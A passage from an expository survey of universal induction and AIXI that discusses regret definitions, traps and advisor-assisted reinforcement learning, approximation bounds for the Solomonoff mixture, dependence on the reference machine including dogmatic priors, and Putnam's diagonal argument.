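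Regret then compares the agent with a rival that already knows both the template and the n bits. The agent can learn the template from experience, but if the bits are random and appear only in a password, it can find them only by brute force. On this diagnosis, the comparison is unfair, and the problem lies more in how regret is defined than in the agent.

The proposed remedy is a weaker rival that knows how the lock works but not the password. To define this rival for every environment, Kosoy borrows the notion of sophistication, which separates the structured part of a description from the random part. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program p that produces the object from some input y, where the combined length of p and y is close to K. The rest of the description counts as noise. For the lock, p contains the rules and y contains the password.

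An agent that searches the passwords in a sensible order now has little regret, because its rival would have to search too. But the lock takes just as long to open. The new guarantee is only that the agent wastes no more time than anyone in its position would. For individual environments, Kosoy has proposed but not proved a regret bound containing the factor 2^(η(K − P)), where P is the sophistication and η a constant (she also adds a small correction to K). This factor grows exponentially with the number of random bits.

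We can also choose how weak to make the rival. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior behaves the same way however we divide the prior into hypotheses, but its regret depends on that division. Kosoy points out that if we treat the whole prior as a single hypothesis, the agent has no regret, because its rival has no information that the agent lacks. Having no regret against such a weak rival doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything.

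### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that guesses a wrong password loses time but can always try again. Many real mistakes, however, are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if an agent that reaches it must lose reward in proportion to time from then on.

Her example has two actions. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, and using action *b* even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. The agent must choose its first action with no evidence about which environment it is in. Averaged over the two environments, every agent loses half of the available reward, which is 500,000 units over a million steps. Hutter's 2000 paper contains a similar choice between heaven and hell.

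This has little to do with complexity, since both environments have very short programs and a single bit distinguishes them. With the lock, the loss incurred while learning was exponential in K(μ), but here the loss keeps growing with time even though K(μ) is tiny. AIXI's first action depends only on which environment its prior favours, which depends partly on the choice of reference machine. In prediction, by contrast, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out.

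Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on assumptions that set aside the problem of traps. They commonly assume that there are no traps, so the agent can recover from anything. Others assume that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, or count each episode separately and take earlier disasters as given. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for the episodic setting typically explore at random and enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or flying a spacecraft, which are her examples, unless a simulation can reproduce all the details that matter.

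One can also keep the traps and change what counts as an error. Hutter suggested comparing each decision with the best one available in the situation the agent has already reached. Choosing hell is then one mistake, however long its consequences last, and he thought this fairer to an agent that had no way of knowing. Sample complexity counts mistakes in the same way. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore get an excellent score by jumping into a trap at once, because nothing it does afterwards is worse than the alternatives, and they call this a failure of the criterion. For this reason, Sunehag and Hutter want sample-complexity bounds only alongside a requirement that the agent act rationally, and they add that even this does not prevent disaster, "since nothing can".

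An agent could also be cautious. Sunehag and Hutter describe one that first excludes every action that would be disastrous in some environment it considers possible, then chooses optimistically among the rest. It may exclude the best action, and in the heaven-and-hell example it excludes both actions. With a universal prior, the agent would exclude every action, because every action is fatal in some computable environment.

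Kosoy's survey proposes a milder version, the "expanding safety envelope". The agent starts with some actions it knows are safe and may discover other safe actions by exploring them, and so on. One then compares the agent with the best plan that uses only actions it could have discovered in this way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that with a rich prior such discoveries can at best be approximate. The comparison also ignores anything outside the envelope, however valuable.

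In the 2019 paper, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, the agent lets the advisor decide and learns from what the advisor does.

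Kosoy proved that over a horizon of H steps, the agent's regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of decisions it hands to an advisor grows roughly as H^(1/4). When the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret is only 1,000 times larger, and the agent hands over about ten times as many decisions. The theorem covers finite sets of hypotheses about environments with finitely many states, and it requires an advisor who already knows how to stay safe. The advisor removes the danger of traps, but both limits still grow exponentially with the number of unknown bits, because they contain a factor of about N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For a family with 20 hard-coded bits, that factor is about a billion.

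Finally, one can give up guarantees for individual environments and ask only that the agent do as well as possible on average under its prior. AIXI meets this standard by definition, with or without traps. But the agent acts in only one of the environments in the prior, and Kosoy sees no clear reason why a good average should mean good results in that one. The standard is also hard to meet in practice. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* reports that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when every environment is deterministic, so no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. Nine years after he proposed AIXI, Hutter still listed the sense in which it could be optimal as the most important and least well-defined of his questions about optimality in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*.

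## Complex environments with good simple approximations

A forecaster who observes but does not act can often predict far better than the length of the true program suggests. The basic bound on regret, K(μ) bits, counts every bit of that program, including bits that have no noticeable effect on the data. For example, a coin's exact bias may take a thousand bits to write down, but a forecaster needs only the first few digits to predict ten thousand tosses well.

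### Keeping a different term

The proof of the basic bound dropped every term of the universal mixture except the one for the true environment μ. We can instead keep the term for any other computable environment ν. No term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

for every string x. Taking logarithms and comparing with μ gives

log₂( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ K(ν) + log₂( μ(x) / ν(x) )

Now average over the n-bit strings that μ generates. The left side becomes the mixture's expected regret, and the last term becomes the KL divergence of μ from ν over n steps, written Dₙ(μ‖ν). The result holds for every computable ν, so it also holds for the one that makes the right side smallest:

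Dₙ(μ‖ξ) ≤ minimum over ν of [ K(ν) + Dₙ(μ‖ν) ]

K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of the approximation ν, and Dₙ(μ‖ν) measures its inaccuracy. Choosing ν = μ makes the second term zero and gives back the basic bound, so the new bound is never worse. It is better whenever a much shorter program predicts nearly as well as the true one. As with the basic bound, multiplying it by ln 2 gives a limit on the total squared error.

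The K(ν) term in the bound is fixed, while the term for inaccuracy usually grows with n, so the best approximation changes as data accumulate. Suppose a refinement adds 100 bits to a program and reduces the loss by 0.07 bits per observation. The refined version gives the tighter bound after about 1,430 observations. The forecaster doesn't have to decide when to adopt it, because the mixture contains both versions and the bound holds for both.

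Statisticians use the same trade-off. For n independent observations from a distribution p, *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (Barron and Cover, 1991) gives the "index of resolvability" as the minimum over q of L(q)/n + D(p‖q), where L(q) is the description length of the approximation q and D is the divergence per observation. This is the right side of the inequality divided by n.

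### A coin with a thousand-bit bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is roughly 0.53, and writing it exactly takes 1,000 patternless binary digits. K(μ) is then slightly more than 1,000, so the basic bound allows a regret of about 1,000 bits. Assigning heads a probability of one half on every toss has a regret of only 26 bits after 10,000 tosses, so the basic bound is vacuous by a wide margin.

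Let ν be a coin whose bias is the true one rounded to m binary digits. Its program contains those m digits and some fixed instructions. Rounding changes the bias by at most 2^(−m−1), and near one half an error of δ in the bias costs about 2.9 · δ² bits per toss. For 10,000 tosses this gives:

| Digits kept | Cost of the digits (bits) | Largest cost of rounding (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
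| 4 | 4 | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 12 | under 0.001 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

With seven or eight digits, the mixture's regret is at most about 8 bits plus a constant for the instructions and for stating how many digits follow. If the constant is 20 bits, this bound is about 27 bits, which is no better than the 26 bits of regret from blind guessing. But after a million tosses, blind guessing has a regret of about 2,600 bits, while the mixture's bound has risen only to about 31.

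Each extra binary digit halves the rounding error, which divides the resulting prediction loss by four. A forecaster therefore needs four times as many tosses before the next digit is useful, so the number of useful digits after n tosses is about half of log₂ n. All thousand digits would be useful only after about 2^2000 tosses, a number with 603 decimal digits.

Another choice of ν is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The rule averages over all possible biases, so its program contains no digits of the true bias. Over 10,000 tosses of a nearly fair coin, it loses about 5.6 bits more than a forecaster who knows the bias, and over a million tosses about 8.9 bits more. The mixture's regret exceeds the rule's regret by at most the length of a short program for the rule. Hutter notes that for essentially all models with d adjustable parameters,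 the regret from this kind of averaging grows like d/2 times the logarithm of n. For a computable bias, the mixture's regret never exceeds about K(μ), so the mixture eventually does better than Laplace's rule on an exactly fair coin.

For the forecaster with four hundred monthly sales figures, the average squared error is guaranteed to stay below 0.01 only if the program is at most about 92 bits long. If the sales follow a model with 20 adjustable parameters, learning the parameters takes roughly 20 · ½ · log₂ 400, or 86 bits. The remaining 6 bits are too few to describe the form of the model and cover its inaccuracy. Rounding the parameters gives a much better guarantee than using their exact values, but it still doesn't guarantee an error below 0.01.

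### A block of a thousand bits

A source that repeats a block of 1,000 patternless bits forever also has a K(μ) slightly more than 1,000. A good approximation is the environment that tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and then repeats the results forever. Its program is short because it contains none of the block's bits. Its loss is 1 bit per step during the first block and zero afterwards.

During the first block, no computable environment ν does much better than blind guessing once the length of its program is counted. A program for ν and a code based on its probabilities can describe the first n bits in about K(ν) + Dₙ(μ‖ν) bits. Since the bits are patternless, they have no description much shorter than n bits, so this sum cannot be much less than n, the regret of blind guessing.

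The table gives the new bound on regret for the two sources, leaving out the fixed terms. The basic bound is about 1,000 bits in every case.

| Observations | Coin with a 1,000-bit bias | Repeating 1,000-bit block |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 6 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 7 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1 million | 11 bits | 1,000 bits |

Each bit of the block determines one observation in every repetition. The digits of the bias only shift the odds, each half as much as the one before. One environment can therefore be much harder to learn than another of equal complexity, depending on how much of the description affects the observed data.

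Many sources lie between these two. One example is a coin whose bias changes to an arbitrary new value at irregular moments, about once every 1,000 tosses. A simple ν gives each toss a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing a change and restarts Laplace's rule after each one. Each change adds about 11 bits of regret for the timing and 4 or 5 for learning the new bias, so ν's regret grows by about 0.016 bits per toss for as long as the changes continue. This is much slower than the growth from blind guessing, which is about 0.19 bits per toss if the biases are typically around three quarters.

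### Environments with no program

If no program can compute an environment's probabilities, K(μ) is infinite, the environment has no weight in the mixture, and the basic bound gives no limit. But the derivation of the new inequality requires only ν to be computable, so μ can be any environment.

For example, a coin may have an uncomputable bias, as it would if the bias were drawn at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that every uncomputable number has computable numbers arbitrarily close to it, so rounding still works. Laplace's rule also still works, and its extra loss of about 5.6 bits over 10,000 tosses is the same whether or not the bias is computable. More generally, if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable environment, then so does the mixture.

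At the other extreme is a hypothetical device that prints the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program made of coin flips eventually halts. These digits are uncomputable and as patternless as coin tosses. No computable ν can improve on blind guessing by more than a constant, so the smallest total the inequality gives after n digits is about n bits.

People disagree about whether Solomonoff induction still works in such a universe. Its defenders suggest treating the programs in the mixture as forecasting methods instead of possible worlds. Even if nature is uncomputable, any systematic method a person could follow is presumably computable, and the mixture does about as well as the best such method. Sterkenburg makes this precise by noting that on every sequence, whatever produced it, the mixture's regret relative to any predictor it contains is at most minus the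 logarithm of that predictor's weight. He likens this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail but held that it would succeed if any method could.

The defenders' reply also applies to the device that prints Chaitin's constant. Even someone who recognises the constant cannot predict its next digit, but they could use the digits already printed. The first 30 are enough to work out, by a finite but enormous calculation, which programs of up to 30 bits halt. A program can treat each new digit as a coin toss and still use the earlier ones for this calculation. The mixture contains that program, so it can also learn to exploit the device.

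The inequality supports the defenders' claim that the mixture is as good as any computable method, but critics reply that this is only a comparison. If every computable method is useless in some universe, the mixture is useless there too, and nobody has shown that human reasoning would still be computable in a universe with uncomputable physics. Sterkenburg adds that the theory can't guarantee that the mixture converges to the correct forecasts on every sequence where one of its predictors does. Sterkenburg also points out that the mixture of all computable predictors is uncomputable, so a person couldn't follow it.

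The comparison also relies on the set of programs being countable, so that each can have a positive weight. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) describes how, with a larger class that excludes the true process, some predictor may match every member of the class in the long run while every weighted average of the members falls short by a large constant per step. Ryabko recommends a class large enough to include the true process, even at the expense of a worse guarantee. The universal mixture avoids the problem only because it is compared with computable predictors alone.

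### Patterns inside unpredictable data

In many tasks, only part of the data is predictable. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of a sequence in which every bit appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11. The first bit of each pair can come from any source, even an uncomputable one, but the second is always a copy of the first.

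A short program describes an environment that tosses a coin for the first bit of each pair and copies the result to the second. The inequality therefore limits the mixture's total log loss to about n/2 bits plus the length of this program. This alone does not prove that the mixture learns to copy, because if the first bits are partly predictable, the mixture could have lower loss on them and equally higher loss on the copies without exceeding the limit.

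Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff induction learns a computable pattern in part of a sequence even when the rest has no structure, provided its probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. Without this scaling, it can fail on very simple patterns. The result applies to classification tasks such as spam filtering, where the forecaster only has to predict the labels. The emails follow no simple program, but the labels may follow a simple rule given the emails.

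The known guarantee for such patterns is much weaker than the one for whole sequences. Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the total squared error on the copies, or on the bits fixed by any other computable pattern, by a number that grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. With a base of 2 and no other constants, the bound would be about a million for a pattern with a 20-bit program, compared with about 14 for a whole sequence with a program of the same length. They found a polynomial bound for classification rules whose programs run within a fixed computable time limit.

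If the pattern determines only a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that an email with certain words is spam, no one knows whether the ordinary mixture always learns it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a variant does, but the variant relies on an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no program can.

### Noisy data and photographs

Another objection is that the mixture overfits, meaning that it must fit past noise exactly and therefore predicts badly. Critics compare it to PNG, an image format that compresses photographs poorly because it reproduces every pixel exactly, including a great deal of random variation from the camera's sensor. They compare human prediction to JPEG, which keeps the main features and ignores the rest.

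The universal mixture doesn't overfit the noise, because it contains probabilistic environments as well as deterministic ones. A probabilistic environment can describe the scene roughly and give a distribution for the noise without reproducing it. It is penalised only for the probability it didn't assign to the actual pixels. The mixture also avoids overfitting if it contains only deterministic programs. A program that stores all the past noise must also specify the future noise, but equally long programs specify every alternative, so their combined forecast is close to random noise.

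The critics are right that a better model may gain little over a simple approximation. Suppose a photograph has a million pixels of 8 bits each, and noise makes 4 bits of every pixel unpredictable. If PNG stores the photograph in 5 million bits, even a perfect model of the scene and the camera can save only 1 million of them, or a fifth. The other 4 million encode noise that no model can predict, so they don't count towards regret.

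A more serious practical problem is that the limit on regret covers all the data, while the user may care about very little of it. For example, the best approximation for a series of photographs of a traffic light might give a limit of 10,000 bits, which is negligible next to the 4 million bits of noise in a single photograph. But a driver wants to predict only the colour of the light, which is about 1 bit per photograph. The mixture's regret on the colour cannot exceed its regret on the whole image, so the limit of 10,000 bits applies to the colour too. Blind guessing about the colour loses only 1 bit per photograph, so for the first 10,000 photographs the limit does not guarantee that the mixture will do better than guessing.

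### What a long record is worth

So far we have assumed that the forecaster starts with no data. After n observations x, the bound on future errors by Chernov and colleagues replaces K(μ) with K(μ | x) + K(n), where K(μ | x) measures the information still needed to specify μ once x is known.

The extra term is necessary because the basic bound is an average over all possible pasts, and a particular forecaster may have seen an unusual one. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row. The mixture then gives tails a probability of about 2^(−K(1000)) on the next toss. Since the true probability of tails is one half, the expected extra loss on that toss is about K(1000)/2 bits. A fair coin almost never does this, so the case barely affects the average. But Chernov and colleagues proved that every computable environment that gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability has a possible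 past of n steps after which the expected loss on the next step is at least a fixed fraction of K(n), up to a constant.

The second bound, which uses the stricter definition of K(μ | x), depends instead on how unusual the past is, as measured by the randomness deficiency, log₂( ξ(x) / μ(x) ). This is the number of bits by which the mixture outperformed the true environment on x. It is small for a typical past and nearly 1,000 after the 1,000 heads. The bound contains the complexity of the randomness deficiency in place of K(n).

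The second bound can be much tighter than the first. Suppose a source repeats a block of n zeros followed by a 1, and the forecaster has seen one full block. The first bound limits future regret to about K(n) bits, which is at least 20 for most n above a million. The second limits it to about K(K(n)) bits, the few bits needed to specify a number such as 20.

The first bound applies even if the whole environment is uncomputable, as long as its future is computable given the past. For example, an environment might produce a million tosses of a coin with an uncomputable bias and then only zeros. After the millionth toss, a very short program can generate the rest.

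Approximations help here too. The proof of the first bound works just as well if we compare the mixture with a simple model ν of the future instead of the true one. Up to a constant, then,

expected future regret ≤ minimum over ν of [ K(ν | x) + D(μ after x ‖ ν) ] + K(n)

where D covers only the steps still to come. A forecaster with a large record needs a program only for what is new about the next stretch of data, and only as accurately as that stretch requires.

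Suppose the sales forecaster first sees a billion bits of records from 4,096 other firms. Hutter's upper limit for K(n) is about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n, or about 40 bits for a record of this length, which leaves 52 of the 92 bits. Naming the most similar firm takes 12 bits, and three adjustments of 8 bits each take another 24. The remaining 16 bits can cover the model's inaccuracy. Ignoring the constants, the guarantee can now just be met, but only if one of the firms really is similar.

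Hutter also suggests using background knowledge y by giving it to the reference machine as an extra input and weighting each environment by 2^(−K(ν | y)). This avoids the K(n) term. Since K(μ | y) is at most about K(μ), he concludes that extra knowledge never misleads. This is true of the bound, but individual forecasts can still get worse. For example, if y is an archive of growing firms, a firm's first decline becomes more surprising.

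The extra term is more serious for an agent that learns only from rewards. Chernov and colleagues note that it appears in the exponent of the agent's error bound. With a billion-bit record, 40 extra bits multiply that bound by about a trillion.

### Why nobody can compute the minimum in advance

The forecaster would like to know the minimum before relying on the mixture, but finding it requires Dₙ(μ‖ν), which depends on the true environment μ. In the coin example, we could calculate the loss from rounding only because we had assumed the source was a coin with a fixed bias.

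K(ν) is a smaller obstacle, because the length of any program for ν is an upper bound on it. Adding this length to ν's log loss on the existing data gives an upper bound on the mixture's loss on the same data, so a forecaster can try several models and keep the smallest bound. This bounds the mixture's loss, not its regret, and doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable or how well the model will fit future observations.

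For example, 900 patternless bits might come from tosses of a fair coin or from the start of the 1,000-bit block. The best total the forecaster can calculate is about 900 bits in both cases, but the mixture's regret is only a few bits for the coin and about 900 bits for the block.

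## How the choice of programming language affects small samples

Every program length depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which one writes the programs. A rule that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that for every string x

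K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This is because U can run an interpreter for V, a program that makes U behave exactly like V. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so c is at most the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives a second constant for the other direction.

The same holds for the complexity of environments, so U's universal mixture gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's mixture gives it. A forecaster who uses U therefore loses at most c bits more than one who uses V, on any sequence of any length.

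### Choosing the machine before or after the data

In the theorem, we choose the two machines first, and the constant then holds for every string. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the constant as C(U, V), without the string. A constant of 600 bits is less than 0.1 per cent of a complexity of a million bits, but more than half of a complexity of 1,000 bits. Sterkenburg points out that on two fixed machines, the complexities per bit of data converge as the data grow. If we choose the machines after the string, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything".

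In an example from Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, s is the string of results from a million coin tosses. On a natural machine, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long. A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine passes the rest to the natural machine, so it is still universal. On this second machine, s has a complexity of 1 bit.

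This machine does a forecaster little harm, since it adds at most 1 bit to the log loss on any data other than s. It helps only someone who knew s in advance. But an analyst who builds such a machine after seeing the data can give any record a one-bit description, so the short description is no evidence about the source.

Even with the machines fixed in advance, a limit on the difference in total loss doesn't guarantee that two forecasters agree about the next bit. Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. If a computable environment generates the data, both mixtures converge to its probabilities, although Neth argues that someone who uses a computable approximation cannot rely on this convergence.

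### A survey of 400 people

Suppose a psychologist gives 400 people a questionnaire with ten questions and eight possible answers to each. Each answer takes 3 bits to record, so the whole survey takes 12,000 bits uncompressed. Whether that is a lot of data depends on the size of the constant.

*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's view from 1965. He doubted that anyone could choose a machine without being arbitrary, but he expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". The complexity of *War and Peace* would then hardly depend on the machine. A survey is much shorter than *War and Peace*, so a difference of hundreds of bits matters more.

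*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) replaced such guesses with actual programs. Lambda calculus builds every program from functions applied to other functions, and combinatory logic builds programs from two basic operations. The table gives the sizes of interpreters, each written in the language it interprets, and of a universal Turing machine by the physicist Roger Penrose.

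| Language or machine | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | 210 |
| Binary combinatory logic | 263 |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions | 1,269 |
| Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 |

For universal machines based on the first two languages, Tromp also found limits on the translation constants of 130 bits in one direction and 617 in the other. These limits agree with Kolmogorov's guess, and the survey is about twenty times as large as the larger one. But the interpreters and standard libraries of everyday programming languages typically take up millions of bits, so a limit calculated from them would be far larger than the survey.

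Even the small constants can change the conclusions, because a pattern in a survey may save very few bits. A correlation of 0.3 between the answers to two questions saves roughly 0.07 bits per person, or 27 bits for the 400 people. Yet by ordinary statistical standards the evidence is overwhelming, since a correlation this strong would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million such surveys.

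Suppose that describing the correlation adds 20 bits to the program on one machine and 40 on another (these lengths are invented). Including the correlation saves 27 bits in describing the data. On the first machine, this makes the total 7 bits shorter, so the hypothesis that includes the correlation is 128 times as probable as the one that leaves it out. On the second, the total is 13 bits longer, so the hypothesis without the correlation is about 8,000 times as probable. With 800 people, the saving doubles to 54 bits, and the hypothesis with the correlation is more probable on both machines.

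Tromp's two constants allow the difference in length between two hypotheses to change by up to 130 + 617 = 747 bits from one machine to the other. The actual change may be only a few bits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The error bound also depends on the machine. For 12,000 bits of data, it guarantees an average squared error below 0.01 only if the program for the true source is shorter than about 173 bits. If that program is 100 bits long on one machine and 230 bits long on another, the guarantee holds only for the first machine.

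Other results in the theory contain constants too. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the complexity of the first, plus the complexity of the second given the first's shortest program, plus a constant. Tromp shows that this constant is at most 2,288 bits, which is almost a fifth of the survey's length.

### A machine that keeps an agent from experimenting

A forecaster whose machine is poorly suited to the environment loses at most c extra bits. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, the ideal agent with a universal prior, has no comparable guarantee. For any computable policy π (a rule for choosing actions), they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π.

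They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, ν stops paying rewards forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal mixture, and some reference machine produces it.

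Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01. AIXI then gives the environment ν a probability of about 99 per cent, so it expects an average reward below 0.01 if it departs from the policy π. It therefore follows π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01. While it does so, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can lower the probability of ν. AIXI could discover that ν is false only by departing from π.

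Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI then receives a third of the available reward, while random guessing would receive half. An agent that maximizes only its next reward does learn to predict.

Requiring that a machine can imitate a standard machine with a short interpreter would not exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that theirs needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to imitate the standard machine, which is 7 bits in the example. The interpreter that lets the standard machine imitate theirs can also be short, since it mainly has to describe the standard machine, π and ε. Switching to their machine therefore adds at most 7 bits to a forecaster's log loss, but it can make an agent lose nearly all its reward.

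The proof requires ξ to be one of the environments that the prior covers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from π and giving the copy most of the weight.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which every action looks equally good to an agent that lives for m steps. It reads m bits at the start of the program and reverses the agent's action at each step whose bit is 1. Under the prior these bits are random, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because all its programs are longer than m bits.

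These results undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. One such claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. If another policy does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then reward the given policy forever and give the other no reward.

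AIXI also gets the highest score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected reward over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. This holds only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. Otherwise, AIXI can score close to the minimum. If the measure uses a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

More exploration would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, or acting on a randomly picked hypothesis, as Kosoy's agent with an advisor does. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent whose average shortfall in value tends to zero on any reference machine. But BayesExp has to take actions that it believes are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. As with sample complexity, its average shortfall can also tend to zero because it has entered a trap.

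### Small machines and informed machines

Using the smallest machine available can limit the arbitrariness. A machine with a 210-bit interpreter has no room for a hidden million-bit string. Tromp calls his definition of complexity arguably the simplest possible, and conjectures that no binary version of lambda calculus has a smaller interpreter for itself.

Leike and Hutter object that requiring short interpreters only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used for comparison, since an interpreter's length depends on the language it is written in. What counts as simple also differs between minimal languages. The shortest operator that lets a function call itself takes 25 bits in Tromp's lambda calculus and 35 in his combinatory logic. If nothing else differs, those 10 extra bits give a hypothesis that needs this operator about a thousand times less weight in combinatory logic.

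Another approach, taken by Solomonoff (2009) in *Algorithmic Probability*, is to use the reference machine to encode everything the statistician knows before seeing the data. He acknowledges that with small samples, differences between machines "can modify results considerably". He long considered this dependence on the machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but he came to see it as a desirable feature.

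The psychologist could follow this advice by choosing a language with short commands for correlations and other patterns common in questionnaires. This may well improve the forecasts, but the improvement depends on what the psychologist knows about questionnaires, and the theorem doesn't help choose the commands.

### Averaging over all machines

Instead of choosing one machine, Müller tried to find a natural probability distribution over all of them. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. If the odd machine from the coin-toss example gets a 1 as its first bit, it behaves like the natural machine from then on. Making the natural machine behave like the odd one would take about a million particular bits. A random walk that feeds in random bits and stays among universal machines should therefore spend much more time at natural machines. Each machine's probability would be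 the long-run share of time the walk spends there.

But Müller proved that no such long-run distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each slightly different from the one before. The walk moves along the chain with probability 1/2 at the first stage, then 3/4, then 7/8 and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives a more than 28 per cent chance that the walk continues forever and never returns to its starting point.

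The method works for some smaller sets of machines. In one example, a particular string of input bits resets every machine to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and other choices give different probabilities.

Müller thinks every similar attempt must fail, because nothing in the theory determines how strings represent things in the world. The psychologist could record the survey person by person or question by question, and number the eight answers in any order. A program can convert any of these codes into any other, but the same survey may have a different complexity in each. If a set of machines gives a well-defined distribution, relabelling all their outputs gives another set that works equally well. One can still prefer some codes as more natural, but this preference must come from outside the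 theory.

### Is a reference machine just a prior?

Sterkenburg states a theorem that universal machines yield exactly the mixtures obtained by assigning computable positive weights to all semicomputable environments. Choosing a machine is therefore mathematically equivalent to choosing an ordinary Bayesian prior, with the unusual requirement that it exclude none of these environments.

Even the preference for short programs depends partly on how we describe the prior. When fair coin tosses determine a program's bits, programs of equal length get equal weight. With a biased coin, their weights can be very different. Yet *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) proves that other computable distributions over the input bits, such as tosses of a biased coin, produce the same class of universal priors, provided they give no single infinite sequence a positive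 probability.

Whatever the machine, most complex hypotheses must have low probability, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, so nearly all long programs must have less. But this limit does not determine which of two particular hypotheses about the survey deserves more weight. Sterkenburg therefore thinks that arguments for a natural machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, meaning a preference for some patterns over others.

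## What is lost when the prior is replaced by a computable method

Anyone who wants to forecast with a universal prior has to replace it with a program, and every such program fails on some computable sequence that the universal mixture would learn. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

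For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than blind guessing. Starting from the empty history, a program can run the predictor on the bits so far, append a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and repeat this forever. The program can do this because the predictor is computable. The predictor loses at least 1 bit per step on the resulting sequence, while giving each bit a probability of one half would lose exactly 1.

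The sequence can be very simple. If ties go to 0, the sequence built against a predictor that always gives one half consists only of 0s. The sequence built against Laplace's rule is 010101…, because the rule counts the ones and ignores their order.

Adding the missing sequence to the predictor's hypotheses gives an improved predictor, but that predictor has a missing sequence of its own. A program for the new sequence needs only the improved predictor's program and a few extra instructions. If that predictor's program is 10,000 bits long, K(μ) is at most slightly more than 10,000. The same figure limits the number of wrong guesses the universal mixture makes, whereas the computable predictor may guess wrong at every step.

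Sterkenburg presents this as a conflict between requiring a predictor to learn every computable sequence and requiring it to be computable itself. The argument is less damaging in practice, because data such as sales figures do not come from a process that runs the predictor and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Such a process also takes at least as long to run as the predictor, so a slow predictor could still learn every sequence that a fast program can generate.

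### Approaching a forecast without knowing how close it is

Defenders of the mixture reply that a computer can at least approximate it. How useful this is depends on the kind of approximation. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. It is semicomputable if a program can print increasing lower bounds that converge to it. It is limit-computable if a program can print estimates that converge to it, even if some estimates are further from it than earlier ones.

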